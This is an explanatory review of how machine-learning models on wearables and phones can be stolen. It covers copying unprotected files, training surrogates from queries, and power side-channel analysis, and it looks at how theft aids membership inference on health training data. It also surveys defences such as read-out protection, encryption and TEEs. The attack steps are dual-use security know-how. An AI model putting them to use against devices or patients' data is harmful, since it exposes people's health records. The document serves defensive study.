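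Apple's own software shows a similar lack of encryption. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 models and model fragments from Apple's system software and two test devices. They found readable parameters in 368 of them, or 32%. The other 68% may also be unprotected, because the researchers examined only a small sample of each file and found no encryption in any format they recognised. However, the evidence of readability is weak for 43 of the 281 parameter files they counted as readable, because each of those samples contained only a single repeated value.

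Apple seals its system files against changes, but this does not stop anyone from reading them. It also distributes its system software publicly, so a thief may not need a device. Agyemang and colleagues converted 155 of the compiled models into a form that ran with Apple's standard developer tools.

The researchers found eight health models on a simulated iPhone, one of their test devices, but did not examine any Apple Watch software. They also found that Apple reuses models across products. Of the 100 compiled models in its television software, 84 matched one from another Apple system, 51 of them byte for byte. If Apple also reuses models between its phones and watches, a thief could copy a watch's model from a phone.

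To steal a model from a simpler wearable, a thief would need to read the microcontroller's memory. In their 2024 survey of TinyML security, Huckelberry and colleagues rate this as a low-complexity attack that requires physical access. Many chips have built-in safeguards against it, but these help only if the manufacturer has switched them on. Compiling the model into machine code also makes theft harder but doesn't fully prevent it. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of attacks on phone models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe a tool that turns some compiled models back into networks that a thief can retrain.

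A copied model is useful only if the thief knows how to prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs. The Arduino heartbeat classifier, for example, would give meaningless labels unless the thief cut and rescaled the heartbeats correctly. Agyemang and colleagues had this problem with Apple's filter for US text messages. They found the network but not the component that turns text into numbers, so they had to invent a substitute.

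A thief can sometimes get around this by making the original app do the preparation. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes DeMistify, a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.7%).

### Why published attacks often fail on real products

Nayan and colleagues also tried to reproduce published attacks. They gave two graduate students up to a week to get each project's code working, then tried representative tools on models from real apps. Copying unprotected files worked well, but the other methods did not:

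- **Reading decrypted models from memory.** They tried ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable copy. Some apps could not be modified to work with the tool, and others required a foreign phone number or a local bank account before they would run the model.
- **Side channels.** One tool reproduced its published results but failed on real models because their log files were incompatible. The other worked only with four outdated architectures.
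- **Training a surrogate.** The tool reached 92 to 94% accuracy in its original setting but could not load any of the eight real models in the right format.

These results show that research software is fragile, but not that the models resisted attack. A thief who wants one valuable heart model can spend months adapting a tool to it. Automating the theft of thousands of protected models looks much harder. Huang and colleagues also consider theft "far from trivial" in practice, because developers may use their own encryption and frameworks.

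Nayan and colleagues doubt that surrogate attacks are practical on small devices, since 10,000 queries would use a noticeable amount of power and the defender could cut the attacker off. This objection is reasonable if the device belongs to someone else. But an attacker who owns the wearable can recharge it, and if it works offline, the manufacturer may never detect the attack.

### Training a surrogate on the model's answers

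In a surrogate attack, the attacker feeds recordings into the device, notes its answers and trains another network to reproduce them. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8-bit image classifiers for microcontrollers. The attacker did not know the model's architecture or parameters and saw only its labels, but could bypass the camera and send images directly to the chip.

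The researchers took larger networks already trained on other images and trained them further on 50,000 images with the target's labels. When the task was sorting images into ten categories, these surrogates agreed with the target 82.7 to 83.8% of the time and were about as accurate. When the task was detecting whether an image contained a person, they agreed with the target 79.4 to 82.1% of the time but were only 70 to 72% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the target.

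At the speeds measured on three boards, 50,000 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours. Quantisation offered no clear protection, since surrogates of the quantised models did about as well as surrogates of the 32-bit versions.

Huckelberry and colleagues gave their attacker a considerable advantage by using images from the same collection that had trained the target model. Someone copying a classifier trained on the public MIT-BIH heartbeat database could also use data from the original collection, but Apple's study data is not public, so copying its hypertension model would require other recordings.

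High agreement would also be easier to achieve on heart signals, because a useless copy that always output "normal" would usually match the original model. A convincing test would need a separate agreement figure for each type of beat.

How long a surrogate attack takes depends on how often the device produces an output. The Arduino classifier takes about 200 milliseconds per heartbeat, so running 50,000 inputs sent directly to the chip would take 2.8 hours. Playing them through the electrodes at 70 beats a minute would take about 12 hours. If Apple's hypertension algorithm needed 30 days of new recordings for each output, collecting 50,000 outputs from one unmodified watch would take more than 4,000 years. To imitate such a model, a thief would probably have to get the software running outside the watch, and a thief who could do that would have little reason to imitate the model instead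 of copying it.

An attacker needs fewer queries when the model returns more detailed outputs. The closest evidence on biosignals is Lee and colleagues' attack on cloud ECG models, which used only 1,000 embeddings to train a useful substitute.

### Working out parameters from power use

Most attempts to recover a model's parameters from a chip's power use rely on correlation power analysis, a method that researchers developed for stealing encryption keys. It targets a network's weights, the parameters that multiply its inputs, and works in four steps:

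1. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records a power trace for each.
2. For every plausible value of the first weight, the attacker calculates the numbers the chip would have produced and predicts how its power use would vary.
3. The attacker keeps the value whose predictions best match the traces.
4. The attacker uses that value to work out the next weight, and continues through the network layer by layer.

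*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) reports that early experiments in stealing models included attacks on the Arduino Uno's processor. These attacks have usually recovered only some of a network's weights.

In *Guess My Weight* (2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered one 32-bit weight exactly from an STM32F303, a wearable-class microcontroller. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 power traces. To learn how the chip's power use varied, the researchers first recorded 50,000 traces on the same board they later attacked. Their network had only 67 weights, and they targeted the easiest one. It was the first in the calculation, so the attacker could choose the number it multiplied.

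### Why a whole network is harder

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) asked whether correlation power analysis could recover every layer of a trained network. They simulated an attacker who could see exactly how many bits changed at each step of the calculation. The simulated attacks targeted image classifiers that used 16-bit floating-point numbers and, for comparison, AES, a widely used encryption method.

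| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1 | 16 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, whereas the network figures are for making a copy as accurate as the original. An exact copy of a network is much harder to get, and even 150,000 perfect traces were not enough to recover every weight in the eight-layer network.

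One reason is rounding. The gaps between the values a 16-bit floating-point number can store widen as the numbers get larger. Between 1 and 2 the gap is about 0.001, but between 8 and 16 it is about 0.008. Suppose the chip has a running total of 8 and adds an input of 1 multiplied by an unknown weight. If the weight is 1, the new total is 9. If the weight is 1.001, the total should be 9.001, but the chip rounds it to 9. An attacker who measures the stored total therefore cannot tell the two weights apart.

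Neighbouring candidates for a weight become harder to tell apart as a calculation proceeds, because running totals tend to get larger. Qaiss and colleagues found that neighbouring candidates gave the same result for about a quarter of inputs for the first weight in a sum, about half for the second, and nearly all for weights late in long sums.

Deep layers also give the attacker less varied data. A classifier gradually discards differences between inputs until only the category is left, and many of its internal values become zero. The attacker needs variety because a weight that always multiplies the same number is hard to infer. In VGG-11, approximate recovery took 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, which suggests depth matters more than size.

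Realistic inputs helped because they kept the deeper layers' outputs more varied than random inputs did. Someone attacking a heartbeat classifier would therefore probably want real ECGs.

### Why an approximate copy is enough

The rounding that prevents an attacker from recovering a weight's exact value also makes small errors in the copy harmless. If weights of 1 and 1.001 lead to the same total, a copy with the wrong weight behaves like the original. Later steps remove other errors, for example by replacing negative values with zero. If a weight only ever multiplies zero, the attacker cannot recover it but doesn't need it.

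Partial copies can be useful too. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, which took less data than training a whole network to similar accuracy.

In *P2W*, Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues (2025) used rough estimates of a model's weights as the starting point for training a new one. To get these estimates, they trained a network to translate power traces into weights, using a programmable copy of the target chip. They then needed only one trace from the target itself. The new model's average accuracy was 37% when they trained it on a small dataset alone and 97% when they started from the estimated weights. The 37% is a weak baseline, though, because a thief could often start from a publicly available model without measuring anything.

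### How much protection does noise give?

Real measurements contain noise from the equipment and from the chip's other activity. With even a small amount of noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed about 100 times as many traces. At a noise level they considered realistic, they used 12.24 million traces on a network called EfficientNet-B0 and exactly recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

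They estimated this noise rather than measuring it, adjusting their simulation until it roughly matched the published results of BarraCUDA, an earlier attack on a graphics processor for robots and other embedded devices. A graphics processor does many calculations at once, which makes each one harder to isolate. A simple microcontroller does far fewer at a time, so its traces are probably much clearer. Fillo and colleagues needed only 171 traces to attack their microcontroller, but they sought a single weight and had already profiled the board, so the comparison is loose.

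A different method may also avoid some of the difficulties. In networks that replace negative values with zero, each unit switches on or off as its input crosses a boundary. Coqueret and colleagues use electromagnetic traces to tell whether a unit is on, find inputs that lie on its boundary and calculate the weights from those inputs. For models designed to run on an STM32 microcontroller, they report that their copies agreed with the original 93.2% of the time for a network with 1.7 million parameters and 88.4% of the time for a shortened MobileNet. Their attacker knows the architecture but needs no training data. This suggests that the obstacles reported by Qaiss and colleagues limit correlation power analysis more than side-channel theft in general.

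Both sets of results are for networks that use floating-point numbers. Coqueret and colleagues tested 32-bit and 64-bit data. Their method depends on locating boundaries precisely, which may be harder with 8-bit values.

### Are small 8-bit models easier to steal?

Wearable models are often shallow, so depth probably gives them little protection. Nagarajan and Polachan's heartbeat network has six layers, fewer than the network that Qaiss and colleagues copied with 5,000 perfect traces. The Arduino classifier could produce 5,000 traces in 17 minutes. Producing 12.24 million would take about 28 days, which is feasible for someone who owns the device.

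Using integers may make the attack even easier. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, compared with 65,536 bit patterns for a 16-bit one. Many quantised models, including those that Sanjaya and Mishra tested, also keep running totals in a wider format and rescale them afterwards. These totals are exact, so two different weights give different totals unless the input is zero, which removes much of the rounding problem.

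This is inferred rather than measured. Qaiss and colleagues say that integer models may be easier to attack, but leave the question to future work. Sanjaya and Mishra showed that the power use of quantised networks reveals something about their training data, but did not try to recover weights. In Coqueret and colleagues' comparison of methods for copying a model faithfully, the only ones tested on 8-bit models worked by deliberately causing hardware faults.

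Some obstacles would remain. Different totals can contain the same number of 1s in binary and so use similar amounts of power. Deep layers would still have less varied data, and this problem could be worse with heartbeats, which resemble one another more than photographs do.

A thief would probably try power analysis only after easier methods had failed. If the manufacturer has left the chip's memory readable, the thief can copy the firmware and get every parameter exactly, even if the parameters would be hard to recover from power traces.

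## How do leakage and model theft strengthen each other?

Information that leaks from a heart monitor can make its model easier to copy. Even if the thief only wants to sell a cheaper monitor, the copy would also help anyone trying to find out whose recordings trained the original model.

### The attack in two steps

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, write the combined attack as two functions. Let *f* be the victim model, *D* the attacker's own data, *g* the surrogate and *x* a recording of the person in question:

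1. Theft: (*f*, *D*) → *g*
2. Membership inference: (*x*, *g*, *D*) → member or non-member

The attacker has the victim model *f* label inputs from *D* in the theft step, then uses *D* to train shadow models or set a threshold in the membership step. An attacker who reads the model straight from the chip needs no data for the theft, and the stolen model *g* is identical to *f*. Otherwise *g* is an imitation, and the membership step works only if *g* has picked up traces of the original training data.

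### What a copy adds

The most dependable gain from stealing a model is access to its scores. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) checked 24 popular Android apps that use machine learning, and all of them returned only a label. Someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computer can see every number it computes.

Sanjaya and Mishra's microcontroller experiments give an idea of what scores are worth. For comparison with their power attack, they ran one membership attack that used only labels and another that used the full set of scores. These are the results for their simpler network, with eight-bit weights and image data:

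| Images | AUC, labels only | AUC, scores | Members identified, labels only | Members identified, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.66 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.60 | 0.68 | 5.2% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| CINIC10 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 17.3% | 39.3% |

The last two columns are for a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the score attack identified roughly twice the share of members that the label attack did from the two badly overfit models, CIFAR10 and CINIC10, but only half the share from the two models that worked well on new images. The comparison somewhat favors the label attack, which used 256 comparison models while the score attack used four. Still, a commercial heart monitor should be more like the two models that worked well on new images, so scores alone may not help a thief much.

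A copy also lets the attacker calculate gradients, which measure how the model's error on a recording would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training drives these gradients towards zero for the examples it uses, so small gradients suggest that a recording was in the training data, as *ImpMIA* (2025) explains. An attacker who sees only the model's confidence scores can already work out some of this information. In a typical classifier, the gradient for the correct label's raw score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the model's confidence in that label, so a confidence of 0.99 gives −0.01 and 0.70 gives −0.30. The gradients for the parameters also depend on the model's internal values, which only a copy reveals.

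Researchers disagree about whether the internal values add much. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that they add nothing under certain assumptions. The main one is that training produces parameters *w* with probability proportional to

exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ℓ(*w*, *z*ᵢ)),

where ℓ(*w*, *z*ᵢ) is the model's error on training record *z*ᵢ and *T* reflects the randomness of training. Adding one more record *z* multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ(*w*, *z*)/*T*). Apart from a threshold, the evidence for membership therefore depends only on the model's error on that record, which an attacker can calculate from the scores.

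Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that neural networks don't learn this way. Developers usually train them with stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters in distinct steps, each based on a small batch of data. For networks trained with this method, the best possible attack also depends on the gradients and how quickly they change, so the attacker needs access to the parameters. An attack based on this result outperformed earlier ones in simple settings.

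This attack would need fewer computing resources on a small model. For the Arduino heartbeat classifier, a full table of how each gradient changes with each parameter has 18,500² ≈ 342 million entries, which would fit in a laptop's memory. However, Suri and colleagues' theory assumes that the targeted record is not an extreme outlier, and a participant with a rare heart condition might be one. Rounding a model to eight bits could also obscure the small gradients that the attack uses.

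*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box attacks, and that white-box access is often unfeasible. The claim about access is weak for models on devices, since Nayan and colleagues could read almost half of the models in their Android collection without breaking any protection. The claim about effectiveness is untested on heart signals. In Wang and colleagues' audit of ECG encoders, attackers had access to scores or embeddings but never to the parameters, and the embeddings sometimes revealed less than the scores.

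### Unlimited queries and faster attacks

An attacker can query a stolen copy of the model as often as they like, without draining a battery or leaving any record for the manufacturer to find. This matters most for attacks that repeatedly distort a recording until the model's label changes. If such an attack took 10,000 queries per recording, the Arduino classifier would need 33 minutes for one recording and more than two days for one recording from each of 100 people. An ordinary computer could probably run the same small network thousands of times faster.

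The manufacturer also cannot recall a copy. If it retrains its model without a participant who has withdrawn from a study, older copies will still contain traces of that participant's data. An attacker with copies from before and after the change could learn more by comparing them than from either one alone, as Li and colleagues did with two versions of an image classifier.

Extra queries and gradients help with other attacks too. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) found that adversarial examples, inputs altered to mislead a model, improved membership inference. It left model theft out of the attacks it combined, on the grounds that stealing a model essentially turns black-box access into white-box access.

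An attacker with no interest in the product can still use an imitation of its model to infer whether a person's data was used to train the original. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, replaced hundreds of ordinary shadow models with a few models trained to behave like the target. Their attack outperformed earlier ones with less than 5% of the computation.

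*Towards Preserving Server-Side Privacy of On-Device Models* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) measured how much time an attacker saves by knowing more about how a model is built. The models chose which marketing offer to show a telecommunications customer, and the attacker wanted to find every possible offer and the inputs that would produce it. The paper uses "white-box" in an unusual sense, for an attacker who could see which inputs the model used and the separate classifier for each offer, but not what the classifiers had learned. The black-box attacker saw only the chosen offer and a longer list of inputs, including some that the model ignored.

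| Attack on the neural network | Access | Time to recover all offers |
|---|---|---|
| Working backwards from each classifier's confidence | White-box | 0.05 seconds |
| Trying random values for the inputs used | White-box | 1.5 seconds |
| Trying random values for all inputs, including 1,000 unused ones | Black-box | 55 seconds |

Hiding the model's workings slowed the attack but did not prevent it. The slowest attack took 55 seconds, about 1,045 times as long as the fastest, but a determined attacker can easily wait that long. The result comes from one company's data and concerns business secrets rather than training records, so the ratio would not apply to membership inference on a wearable.

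### Theft and power measurements

Sanjaya and Mishra's power attack requires the model's architecture, which a copy can also supply. But someone with a complete copy can get its scores directly and doesn't need to infer membership from power measurements. The architecture is more useful to someone who couldn't copy the parameters, for example because the manufacturer encrypted them but published the network's design.

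Theft could do more to help an attacker read a wearer's signals. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues found that side-channel attacks on a model's inputs and outputs can fail if the attacker has practised on a device that runs the model differently. A thief with the complete firmware could install it on a second unit, feed it known heartbeats and learn what each rhythm looks like in the power trace. The thief would still need to measure the power use of the victim's device while the victim was wearing it.

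### How leaks make copying cheaper

Leaked scores help an attacker steal a model because they contain more information than labels. A label for one of three rhythms carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, whereas three raw scores of eight bits each can carry up to 24. An attacker who trains a surrogate model on scores therefore learns more from each query.

An attacker who has embeddings can sometimes calculate part of the model exactly. For example, a device might release an embedding of 32 numbers and the raw score that its final layer computes from them. The score is a weighted sum of the 32 numbers plus a bias, so the layer has 33 unknown parameters. If the outputs are not rounded, the attacker can solve for all of them with 33 sufficiently different recordings.

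Explanations can leak in the same way. A heart monitor might highlight the part of a heartbeat that led to its result, which would help a doctor but also show a thief how the model works. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, describes theft attacks that needed fewer queries with explanations than with predictions alone. According to the review, the stolen model can then leak personal data through membership inference.

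If a device shows no output, an attacker may still be able to estimate it roughly from the device's power use. Sanjaya and Mishra identified which of eight ranges the model's confidence fell in with 28.3% accuracy, weighting the ranges equally, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These estimates are too coarse to replace real scores. The model's predicted category was easier to infer, and a thief might use it as an unreliable label when training a surrogate, although Sanjaya and Mishra did not test this.

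### When part of the model is exposed

Running an entire model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can be slow, so some designers put only part of it there and leave the rest in ordinary memory. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the exposed part helps an attacker. Their attack has three stages:

1. The attacker takes a public model with the same architecture and replaces its parameters with the victim's wherever these are exposed.
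2. The attacker trains this surrogate on the victim's labels for a small number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples.
3. The attacker uses the surrogate's confidence scores to infer who or what was in the victim's training data.

The researchers applied it to five designs, using image classifiers and four image datasets. The table compares the attacks' accuracy against each design with their accuracy against a fully protected model, averaged over 12 combinations of network and dataset. For theft, accuracy is the share of images the surrogate classified correctly.

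| What the TEE protects | Theft | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Random 20% of layers, with the other layers rescaled to disguise them | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| The 1% of weights with the largest values | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| Last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| First four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| Steps without weights, with the other layers scrambled | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |

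The last of the five designs was no better on average than no protection, because the attacker could recover 95% of the scrambled weights. The paper's introduction gives narrower ranges, 3.76 to 3.92 for theft and 1.16 to 1.28 for membership, but only three of the five designs fall within them.

The ratios for theft are large partly because the surrogates of fully protected models were inaccurate. For AlexNet on CIFAR10, for example, the surrogate's accuracy was 24.4% with full protection, 63.6 to 83.6% with partial protection and 83.7% with none. For membership inference, the baseline was 50%, so the ratios correspond to average accuracies of 58 to 70%.

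That baseline needs some caution because it is exactly 50.00% in all 12 combinations. This looks more like an assumption, or an attack that gave the same answer every time, than 12 independent measurements. The surrogate can also contain information about the victim's training data, because the attacker trains it on the victim's answers. Zhang and colleagues reason that it contains none because it is built from a public model.

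The increases in theft accuracy are more convincing, and they show that an attacker with leaked layers can need far fewer queries. The networks in these tests were much larger than a heartbeat classifier, and the attacker could start from a public model of the same design. An attacker would have a similar opportunity if a smartwatch maker adapted a public pulse model, but would have less to start with if the company trained a small network from scratch.

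### Does an imitation remember the training data?

An exact copy of a model keeps all the information the original contains about its training data, but an imitation is trained only on the original's outputs. Some of that information can be lost when the original produces outputs and when the imitation is trained on them. Neither step can add any, so the best possible attack on the imitation cannot beat the best possible attack on the original.

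In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues trained "teacher" models on private data, then trained "students" on the teachers' scores for other data. Membership attacks were less accurate on average against the students than against the teachers, but some of the private records remained almost as exposed. For the Texas hospital discharge records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than four percentage points for 5% of the training examples.

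One of their examples shows how a model can leak information about a training record that nobody gives it as an input. A teacher trained on a photograph of a red parrot became slightly more likely to predict birds in other reddish images. The researchers used a student's predictions on ten such images, only two of which showed birds, to infer with 73% accuracy whether the parrot photograph was in the teacher's training data. An unusual heartbeat in the training data might also affect a model's predictions for similarly shaped heartbeats from other people, but the researchers did not test biosignals.

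Leakage increased when the student models' training data included near-duplicates of the teacher model's. A thief who queries a heartbeat classifier with a public ECG archive may therefore get a copy that leaks more if the manufacturer trained the classifier on the same archive.

Jagielski and colleagues' student models learned from scores, but many devices give only labels. Li and Zhang (2020) showed in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* that labels can be enough for a membership attack. They trained surrogate models on a victim model's labels for similar images, then used the surrogates' errors to infer which images were in the victim's training data. In one test on CIFAR10 photographs, the attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for guessing "member" whenever the victim classified an image correctly.

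The number of queries may explain much of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' 50% baseline. In one series of tests, Li and Zhang used 5,000 to 42,000 images to imitate a model trained on 7,000, and more images gave better results. Zhang and colleagues allowed a number of queries equal to less than 1% of the training data. Someone who owns a wearable can make far more queries than that, so an imitation may still reveal information even when a TEE fully protects the original model.

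*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that smaller imitations of language models often leaked less about the original's training data. A small surrogate of a wearable's model may also leak less, but this offers little protection because a thief can use a larger surrogate that doesn't have to run on the device.

### Where the chain breaks

A large training set can make the second step fail even with a perfect copy of the model. When Sanjaya and Mishra increased the MNIST training set from 200 to 5,000 images, the AUC of the score-based attack fell from 0.90 to 0.57. At that size it was no better than the power attack, so an attacker would have gained almost nothing by stealing the model to see its scores. Recordings differ from separate images because each person supplies thousands of similar windows, but Wang and colleagues also found the least leakage in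 their largest ECG dataset.

The attacker also needs *x*, so a stolen model cannot produce a list of participants. At best, it helps the attacker check whether specific people took part, using ECGs or pulse recordings the attacker already has from them, prepared in the way the model expects. Suri and colleagues point out that revealing membership is not a serious privacy risk in most situations, and that researchers often use it to measure general leakage. Models trained only on patients with one disease are an exception.

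### Models personalised to one wearer

Some wearables could adjust their models to the wearer, for example by learning that person's normal heartbeat. If a model learned from only one wearer, an attacker who knows whose device it came from also knows whose data trained it. An attacker who doesn't know whose device it was can use the model to help identify the wearer.

Nagarajan and Polachan's arrhythmia detector reconstructs heartbeats and compares the error with a threshold, θ = μ + σ. If a version were trained on a single wearer, the stored values of μ and σ would describe that person's ordinary heartbeats, and the network should reconstruct them better than anyone else's. An attacker who stole the model and had ECGs of several possible owners could run each ECG through it and look for the lowest error. This would be a form of biometric matching that uses the stolen model in place of a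 recording of the owner. Nobody appears to have measured how well it would work, and changes in posture, electrode position or health could raise the true owner's error.

More often, a manufacturer might start with a general model and adjust it slightly. An attacker could then buy a new unit and subtract its parameters from those of the stolen one:

Δ*w* = *w*(personalised) − *w*(general)

If the two units run the same version, the difference between their models contains only what the device learned from its wearer. The thief doesn't have to separate one person's influence from that of thousands of others, as with a general model, because the manufacturer has in effect already done so.

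In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used a general model to label private images, then trained a new model on those labels. This loosely resembles how a watch might use a general model to label its wearer's heartbeats and then learn from them. Even an attacker who had to build their own version of the general model identified as many as 1% of the private images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate expected from guessing. The private set contained thousands of unrelated images, so the result is weak evidence about one person's heartbeats.

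A personalised model also remains sensitive after the device deletes its recordings. Unlike the general model, it exists only on that device and in any backups. Someone who resells a watch needs to erase the model as well as the health history.

### A lost ECG patch

Suppose someone leaves an ECG patch on a train. The patch uses a model to sort heartbeats into rhythms, and it stores two weeks of alerts and the last hour of raw ECG. The manufacturer trained the model on data from 200 patients at one heart clinic, and the patch has since adjusted the model to its wearer.

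| Attacker | Assumptions | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Finder who doesn't know the owner | The memory is readable | A stranger's alerts and heartbeats, without a name |
| Colleague who saw who dropped it | The memory is readable | The owner's alerts, their times and an hour of ECG |
| Hospital employee with named ECGs | The memory is readable and the owner is among the patients on file | Possibly the owner's name, from the raw ECG or the personalised model |
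| Competitor | The memory is readable, or the patch answers enough queries | The model or an imitation of it |
| Someone with a former clinic patient's ECG | They have a copy or a good imitation, and suitable recordings for comparison | Evidence that the patient was or wasn't one of the 200 |
| Partner who tampers with the patch and returns it | They can hide measuring equipment in it and have practised on another unit | Possibly the owner's future rhythm labels |

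A lost patch mainly endangers its owner, who may have no connection with the clinic patient. An attacker could investigate the patient just as well with a new patch from a shop, and would probably prefer one, because the lost patch has adjusted to its owner and this could obscure traces of the original training group. Selling the product is therefore enough to expose the people whose recordings trained it.

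The quality of the copy affects how much the attacker learns about the clinic patient. Suppose the attacker starts with a 5% estimate that the patient took part. If an attack on an exact copy identifies 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, a positive result multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the estimate to about 34%. If the same attack on an imitation identifies only 5% of members at that false-positive rate, a positive result multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the estimate to about 21%. In either case, the patient probably did not take part, and the attacker would need other evidence to conclude that they did.

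### Has anyone carried out the whole attack?

None of these studies stole a model from a commercial health wearable and then used it to identify someone in the training data. Sun and colleagues argue that health monitors are a possible target for membership inference, but they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues carried out both steps, but on image classifiers. The studies of real phone apps, hospital EEGs and wearable-class chips each cover only one step.

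The Arduino heartbeat classifier would suit a first complete test. Researchers could train it on half of the 47 people in the MIT-BIH database, read the model back from the chip, and use heartbeats left out of training to try to work out whether each person was in the training half. The result would be imprecise with so few people, but both halves would at least come from the same database.

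## Can the model be locked away on such small hardware?

The easiest way to steal a wearable's model is to copy it from the chip, and many microcontrollers have settings that block this. Protecting the model while it runs is harder, because stronger defences need memory, time or special circuits that a small device may lack.

### Protecting the stored copy

In their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues rate several basic protections as practical for TinyML. The simplest is read-out protection. Engineers program and test a chip through debugging connections, and a thief can use the same connections to copy its memory. On the widely used STM32 microcontrollers, the strictest setting blocks this copying but still allows firmware updates. Read-out protection adds no work to each inference.

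The simplest chips offer less protection. On some small STM32 models, read-out protection covers permanent storage but not working memory. Another setting lets the processor run code that no one can read, but on some of these chips it covers as little as 512 bytes, which is too small for even Tran and colleagues' tiny arrhythmia classifier, which needs 3.86 kilobytes.

Keeping the stored model encrypted also adds little delay. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), a system for running models securely on microcontrollers, took 19 milliseconds to check and decrypt 5 kilobytes and 77 milliseconds for about 40 kilobytes. At that rate, a model the size of the Arduino heartbeat classifier would take about 40 milliseconds, once per session. As with phone apps, though, encryption alone leaves a decrypted copy in memory while the model runs.

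Model updates also need protection. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a TinyML update system that checks only for transmission errors, so an eavesdropper could copy a new model in transit or an attacker could send a false one. A more secure alternative uses about 55 kilobytes of storage, including its networking software.

Secure boot protects against altered firmware. When the device starts, the chip checks the firmware's digital signature using a key the manufacturer built into the hardware. This can stop a controlling partner from installing software that forwards the wearer's heart signals, but it doesn't hide the model. The survey describes the overhead as small. A skilled attacker can sometimes make a chip skip the check by briefly disturbing its power or clock, and the check does not restrict the manufacturer's own updates.

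### Running the model inside a TEE

Arm's TrustZone, a common TEE on phones and smaller devices, divides a processor into a "normal world" for ordinary software and a "secure world" whose memory the normal world cannot read. The secure world can run a whole model by decrypting the weights, doing all the calculations in its own memory and returning only the result. A thief who controls the operating system then has only black-box access to the model.

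Locking the model away does not necessarily hide the wearer's signal. In *TEE-X* (2026), a system for running large image models in TrustZone, the normal world, where the operating system runs, passes the input to the secure world through memory that both can read. If a heart monitor worked the same way, malicious software with control of the operating system could read the heartbeat but not the model.

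Secure memory is scarce partly because of how the hardware divides it. *FlexServe* (2026), a study of language models on mobile devices, reports that TrustZone can mark only a few continuous blocks of memory as secure, for example eight. Reserving a large block also leaves less memory for everything else. In the paper's test, setting aside 8 gigabytes for a language model, far more than a heartbeat classifier needs, slowed a database on the same device from 1,546 to 883 transactions a second.

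Speed is a problem because a device's graphics processor is usually outside the secure world. *TEE-X* does its calculations on the slower main processor because using the graphics processor could expose the weights.

Some designs therefore leave part of the model outside the TEE, but Zhang and colleagues showed that this can make theft much easier. Others disguise the weights mathematically, do the heavy multiplication on the graphics processor, and undo the disguise inside the TEE. *Amulet* reports that earlier disguises had serious flaws, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how to break a newer disguise used for language models.

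### How TensorShield chooses what to hide

Sun and colleagues designed TensorShield to protect a model almost as well as full shielding while hiding much less of it. They assume that the manufacturer started with a public model and trained it further on private data. A thief can download the public model, so there is little point in hiding what the two models have in common.

TensorShield scores each tensor, a block of numbers such as one layer's weights:

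criticality = [(1/*n*) Σ (∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ) Δ*w*ᵢ] × (1 − *s*)

Here *n* is the number of weights in the tensor, ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ is how quickly the model's error changes with a weight, and Δ*w*ᵢ is that weight's latest change in training. The part in square brackets measures how much the tensor contributed to learning. The similarity *s* compares which parts of an image matter most to that tensor in the private and public models. If two tensors both contributed 0.8, but their similarities were 0.95 and 0.30, their scores would be 0.04 and 0.56, and TensorShield would protect the second one first.

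The rest of the method has three steps:

1. The developer simulates a theft with only the highest-scoring tensors protected, and adjusts the selection until the surrogate is at most one percentage point more accurate than it would be against a fully shielded model. To save time, the developer judges this from the early stages of the surrogate's training.
2. The developer finds which values passing between layers differ most between training examples and other inputs. TensorShield adds random masks to these values when they leave the TEE, because they could help with membership inference.
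3. The developer measures whether each protected tensor runs faster inside the TEE or, in disguise, outside it.

In tests on image classifiers, surrogates trained against a model protected by TensorShield were on average 1.03 times as accurate as those trained against a fully shielded model, and membership inference was no more accurate. In one test, TensorShield reached this level of protection by shielding about 8% of the weights, while an older method failed to reach it despite shielding more than 85%.

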